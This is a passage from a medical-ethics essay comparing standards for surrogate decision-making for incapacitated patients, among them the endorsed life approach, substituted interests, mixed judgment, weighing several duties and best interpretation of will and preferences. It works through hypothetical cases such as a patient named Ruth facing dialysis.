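Phillips and Wendler say their approach does not depend on counterfactuals, because it starts from what patients actually endorsed. But Ruth never said whether she would value a life in which her sister washed and dressed her. To apply Ruth's values to that life, her sister will probably have to ask what Ruth would have thought of it. This may be why the commentators Rebecca Dresser and Ho Mun Chan doubted that the approach differs much from ordinary substituted judgment. Dresser thought most surrogates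 would consider roughly the same things whichever interpretation they used.

Phillips and Wendler (2015), in *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, reply that their standard is not the same as asking what the patient would decide, and does not always require asking that. The reply is fair, because they use the patient's hypothetical choice only as evidence of what she valued. If there is no fact about what she would have chosen, the surrogate loses one piece of evidence but can still use the rest. Asking what a patient would have chosen and asking what she valued also give different results whenever she would predictably have acted against her own values, as the man with the regretted fear would have.

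### Sharing the decision with the surrogate

Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed in 2010 that surrogates should apply a patient's values without trying to reproduce the choice she would have made. In their *substituted interests* model, as Sim and Wrigley describe it, the clinicians explain the patient's condition and prognosis, the surrogate shares what she knows about the patient's relationships, wishes and values, and together they work out what would be good for this particular patient. Ruth's doctors might explain that most patients find the sessions tiring but not painful. Her sister might say that Ruth would put up with a lot to keep seeing her family but hated being fussed over. They could then agree on a short trial with as little fuss as possible, without having to imagine Ruth choosing it.

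Phillips and Wendler object that the model can override a patient's deepest commitments. If a Jehovah's Witness wanted to live without ever receiving blood products, his surrogate would treat that as one part of what is good for him and weigh it against the years a transfusion would give him. She might then accept blood for him at 25 but refuse it at 85. She would refuse it at either age under the endorsed life approach.

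The *mixed judgment standard* combines the patient's values with the surrogate's ability to decide. In *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making*, the surrogate asks, "what would I decide in this situation if the patient's values were my own?" The article uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between a person's valuational system, which produces her judgments about what is worth doing, and her motivational system, which moves her to act. On its account, a person acts autonomously when the two agree. An incapacitated patient's motivational system no longer works, so the surrogate substitutes her own and aligns it with what the patient valued. The article calls the resulting decision "jointly autonomous" but admits that this does not strictly preserve the patient's autonomy.

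The article argues that this standard has an advantage over the endorsed life approach, which gives no guidance when a patient's values conflict. Under this standard, Ruth's sister can imagine caring about the family and dreading being a burden, as Ruth did, and then make up her mind.

But if Ruth's brother were the surrogate, he could do the same and reach the opposite decision. Suppose he and his sister agree completely about what Ruth valued, but he is bold and accepts dialysis, while she is cautious and refuses it. The mixed judgment standard nearly always gives an answer, because a surrogate can nearly always decide something, but in a close case the answer depends on who the surrogate is.

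This approach also depends on a counterfactual, but one about the surrogate. The sister does not have Ruth's values, so she has to work out what she would decide if she did. This is easier than working out what Ruth would decide, because the sister can try deliberating from Ruth's point of view and see what she decides. But she may be exhausted and grieving, and might decide differently after a night's sleep. The article's response is that hospitals should give surrogates enough support to decide well. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide how rested and calm the surrogate should be, just as someone had to decide this for the imagined Ruth.

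### Weighing several duties

Sim and Wrigley think these standards are too narrow because each gives priority to one value. Their alternative comes from W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century moral philosopher who held that people have many *prima facie* duties. Each duty gives a real reason to act, but stronger reasons can outweigh it, and no fixed ranking determines which reasons are stronger. A surrogate who follows this approach considers the patient's wishes and welfare together with the benefit to other people.

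They developed the approach for medical research and illustrate it with Arthur Riley, a widower who has had Alzheimer's disease for seven years. Researchers want to enrol him in a placebo-controlled trial of a drug for mood and behaviour. The drug has helped some patients with milder disease, but nobody has tested it at his advanced stage. It may well cause headaches, tiredness or dizziness, and it has a very small chance of harming his heart rhythm or liver function. Riley used to be a doctor and raised money for the British Heart Foundation, but nobody knows of anything he said about taking part in research. His sister-in-law has to decide for him.

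Substituted judgment gives her little help, because Riley's career in medicine and some charity work are only weak evidence that he would have agreed. The best interests standard is no more helpful, since nobody knows whether the drug would help him. Sim and Wrigley argue that the weak evidence of his willingness, the possible benefit to him and society's need for better treatments can together justify enrolling him, even though none would do so alone.

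The counterfactual is now one consideration among several, so it no longer has to be settled. The sister-in-law could give some weight to a 60 per cent chance that Riley would have agreed, and if the question had no answer, she would still have the other considerations. But Sim and Wrigley don't say how to weigh them against each other. A more cautious relative could agree about every consideration and still say no, because Riley cannot protect himself and much of the benefit would go to strangers. Sim and Wrigley recognise strong duties not to harm or exploit him, and say that different risks or better evidence of his wishes might change the decision.

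The approach is harder to apply to ordinary treatment. If benefits to other people count, Ruth's sister might have to consider whether another patient could make better use of the dialysis machine. Many people would say that this is the hospital's concern and that the person speaking for Ruth should ignore it. Sim and Wrigley are writing about research, so they do not dispute this.

### Interpreting will and preferences

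A standard from disability rights law gives more attention to the person as she is now. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. General Comment No. 1, which the committee that monitors the Convention published in 2014, states that if it is not practicable to determine an adult's will and preferences after significant efforts, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace a judgment of best interests.

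Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues against the obvious reading of "best interpretation" as the most accurate one, because interpreting people can change what they want. For example, a man who has no idea what he wants for dinner may decide that fish would be perfect after a friend mentions that they have not had it for a long time. It would be a mistake to say that the friend had uncovered a hidden desire, because the man formed it during the conversation.

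The same process can be abusive. Skowron describes a controlling carer who asks "are you really sure?" whenever a disabled person tries to do something independently, and never asks it otherwise. The person may eventually lose the wish to be independent, and the carer could then truthfully report that the person does not want independence. On the accuracy reading, that report would count as a best interpretation. Skowron therefore thinks the standard should govern the whole process, which must respect the person's rights and give her a real chance to form and express her own preferences.

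For Ruth, this means that her sister should observe her now as well as draw on memories. She could take Ruth to see the dialysis unit, sit with her through a session with the radio on, and notice whether she relaxes or pulls at the tubes. Ruth may only develop a settled attitude to dialysis during the trial. Her sister would be learning how the actual Ruth responds, not what a competent Ruth would have chosen. Phillips and Wendler deliberately exclude the wishes that incompetent patients express from their account, so the two approaches could complement each other.

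This helps much less if the patient is in a coma. Skowron notes that writers on the hardest cases often recommend asking what the person would prefer if she could communicate, which is again a counterfactual question.

### A patient who was never competent

Skowron describes Gary, a man with a severe learning disability who has been terrified of hospitals and doctors since a traumatic childhood experience. He enjoys his life and wants to live. He now has a chest infection that is probably pneumonia, and only a hospital can X-ray him and give him the oxygen and intravenous antibiotics he is likely to need. Suppose he has never been able to weigh up a medical decision, so, as with John Storar, there are no earlier competent wishes to consult.

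| Standard | What the surrogate needs | What Gary's life provides |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | His prognosis, fears and pleasures | All of these |
| Authentic life | A way of life to continue | One in which he avoids hospitals, and which may end if he avoids this one |
| Endorsed life | Values he formed while competent | None |
| Substituted interests | His values and relationships, and a medical opinion | Strong likes, fears and attachments |
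| Mixed judgment | Values that the surrogate can adopt | Things he loves, but probably no view of how they fit together |
| Several duties | Everything that bears on the decision | His fear, his enjoyment of life and his need for treatment |
| Best interpretation | His responses, and a process that respects his rights | Two strong wishes that conflict |

Phillips and Wendler restrict their approach to people who were once competent. Extending it to Gary would mean asking whether he endorses or regrets his fear, and he may be unable to think about it in that way. The mixed judgment standard has a similar problem. It counts something as a value only if it helps justify a person's plans, and Gary may not make plans of that kind. His surrogate could adopt his love of life and his terror of hospitals, but she would have to decide for herself how to rank them.

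Skowron thinks the interpreter may have to choose between Gary's two wishes and must then admit that the choice is hers. Saying that Gary "authentically" wants to go to hospital would be misleading, because it would replace Gary, whose wishes conflict, with an imaginary man who had resolved them. The interpreter can still give good reasons for taking him to hospital. He will probably be frightened for a few days, but without treatment he may die. She could reduce his fear by keeping someone he trusts beside him.

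Those reasons are very close to the ones a surrogate would give under the best interests standard. For patients like Gary, the standards differ less in the decisions they lead to than in how surrogates can explain those decisions. A surrogate who says "this is best for him, and we will make it as bearable as we can" makes no claim about a competent Gary, so nobody can refute her by pointing out that many possible competent Garys would choose differently.

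### When the standards disagree

A fallback only works if people can tell when to use it. In Dan Brock's version of the usual ordering, which Sim and Wrigley describe, a surrogate turns to best interests only when she lacks the information for a substituted judgment. Suppose that Ruth's values weakly favour refusing dialysis, but her welfare favours accepting it. Her sister says they know enough about Ruth to refuse on her behalf. Her doctor says they do not, so they should do what is best for her and start it. Each has chosen the standard that supports the decision he or she already preferred, and they cannot use either standard to settle whether they know enough about Ruth.

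The law could fix in advance the order of the standards and the amount of evidence required. A surrogate would then follow substituted judgment only if she had, for example, clear and convincing evidence of what the patient would choose. This makes it harder to pick a standard to suit a conclusion, but not impossible, since Judge Boehm thought he had evidence of that quality about Storar. Brock's rule mentions only missing information, so it also needs amending. Ruth's sister might know everything about Ruth and still find no determinate answer, in which case she has the same reason to turn to best interests as someone who knows nothing.

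Another reply is to stop ranking the standards and weigh everything at once, as Sim and Wrigley recommend and as Sulmasy and Snyder do to some extent. One standard then never gives way to another. But the sister and the doctor can still disagree about the weights, with her giving more to Ruth's values and him giving more to Ruth's welfare.

Patients could also settle who decides by appointing a proxy while they are competent. Wrigley (2015), in *Moral authority and proxy decision-making*, argues that proxies are better seen as advisers. His reasoning is that a proxy with all of the patient's authority could appoint a successor, who could appoint another, until a stranger was making the decisions. If the proxy's authority is limited to prevent this, it is not the patient's own authority, and doctors are not bound to obey her as they would obey the patient. He may expect too much of delegation,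 since people often authorise an agent to sell a house without letting her appoint other agents, and the buyer still has to take the agent's decision seriously. But even a proxy with the final say needs a standard to decide by.

People who are still competent can say how much freedom they want their surrogates to have. They can do this without predicting their illness or forming an opinion about any treatment. Sim and Wrigley cite studies in which people were willing to let a proxy depart to some degree from their stated preferences about taking part in research. Asking instead which standard a patient would have wanted her surrogate to use could lead back to a counterfactual without an answer.

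Ruth never said anything of the kind, so her sister and the doctor have to argue about which standard is fair to her. They can do this without knowing what she would have chosen. They could ask whether weak evidence about a patient's values should be enough to let her die when treatment might give her another good year, and they can expect the same answer to apply to other patients. They may also not need to agree on a standard. A trial of dialysis that stops if it distresses Ruth respects her love for her family, protects her from prolonged fear, and gives her a chance to show how she feels about it, so the sister and the doctor might both accept it for different reasons.
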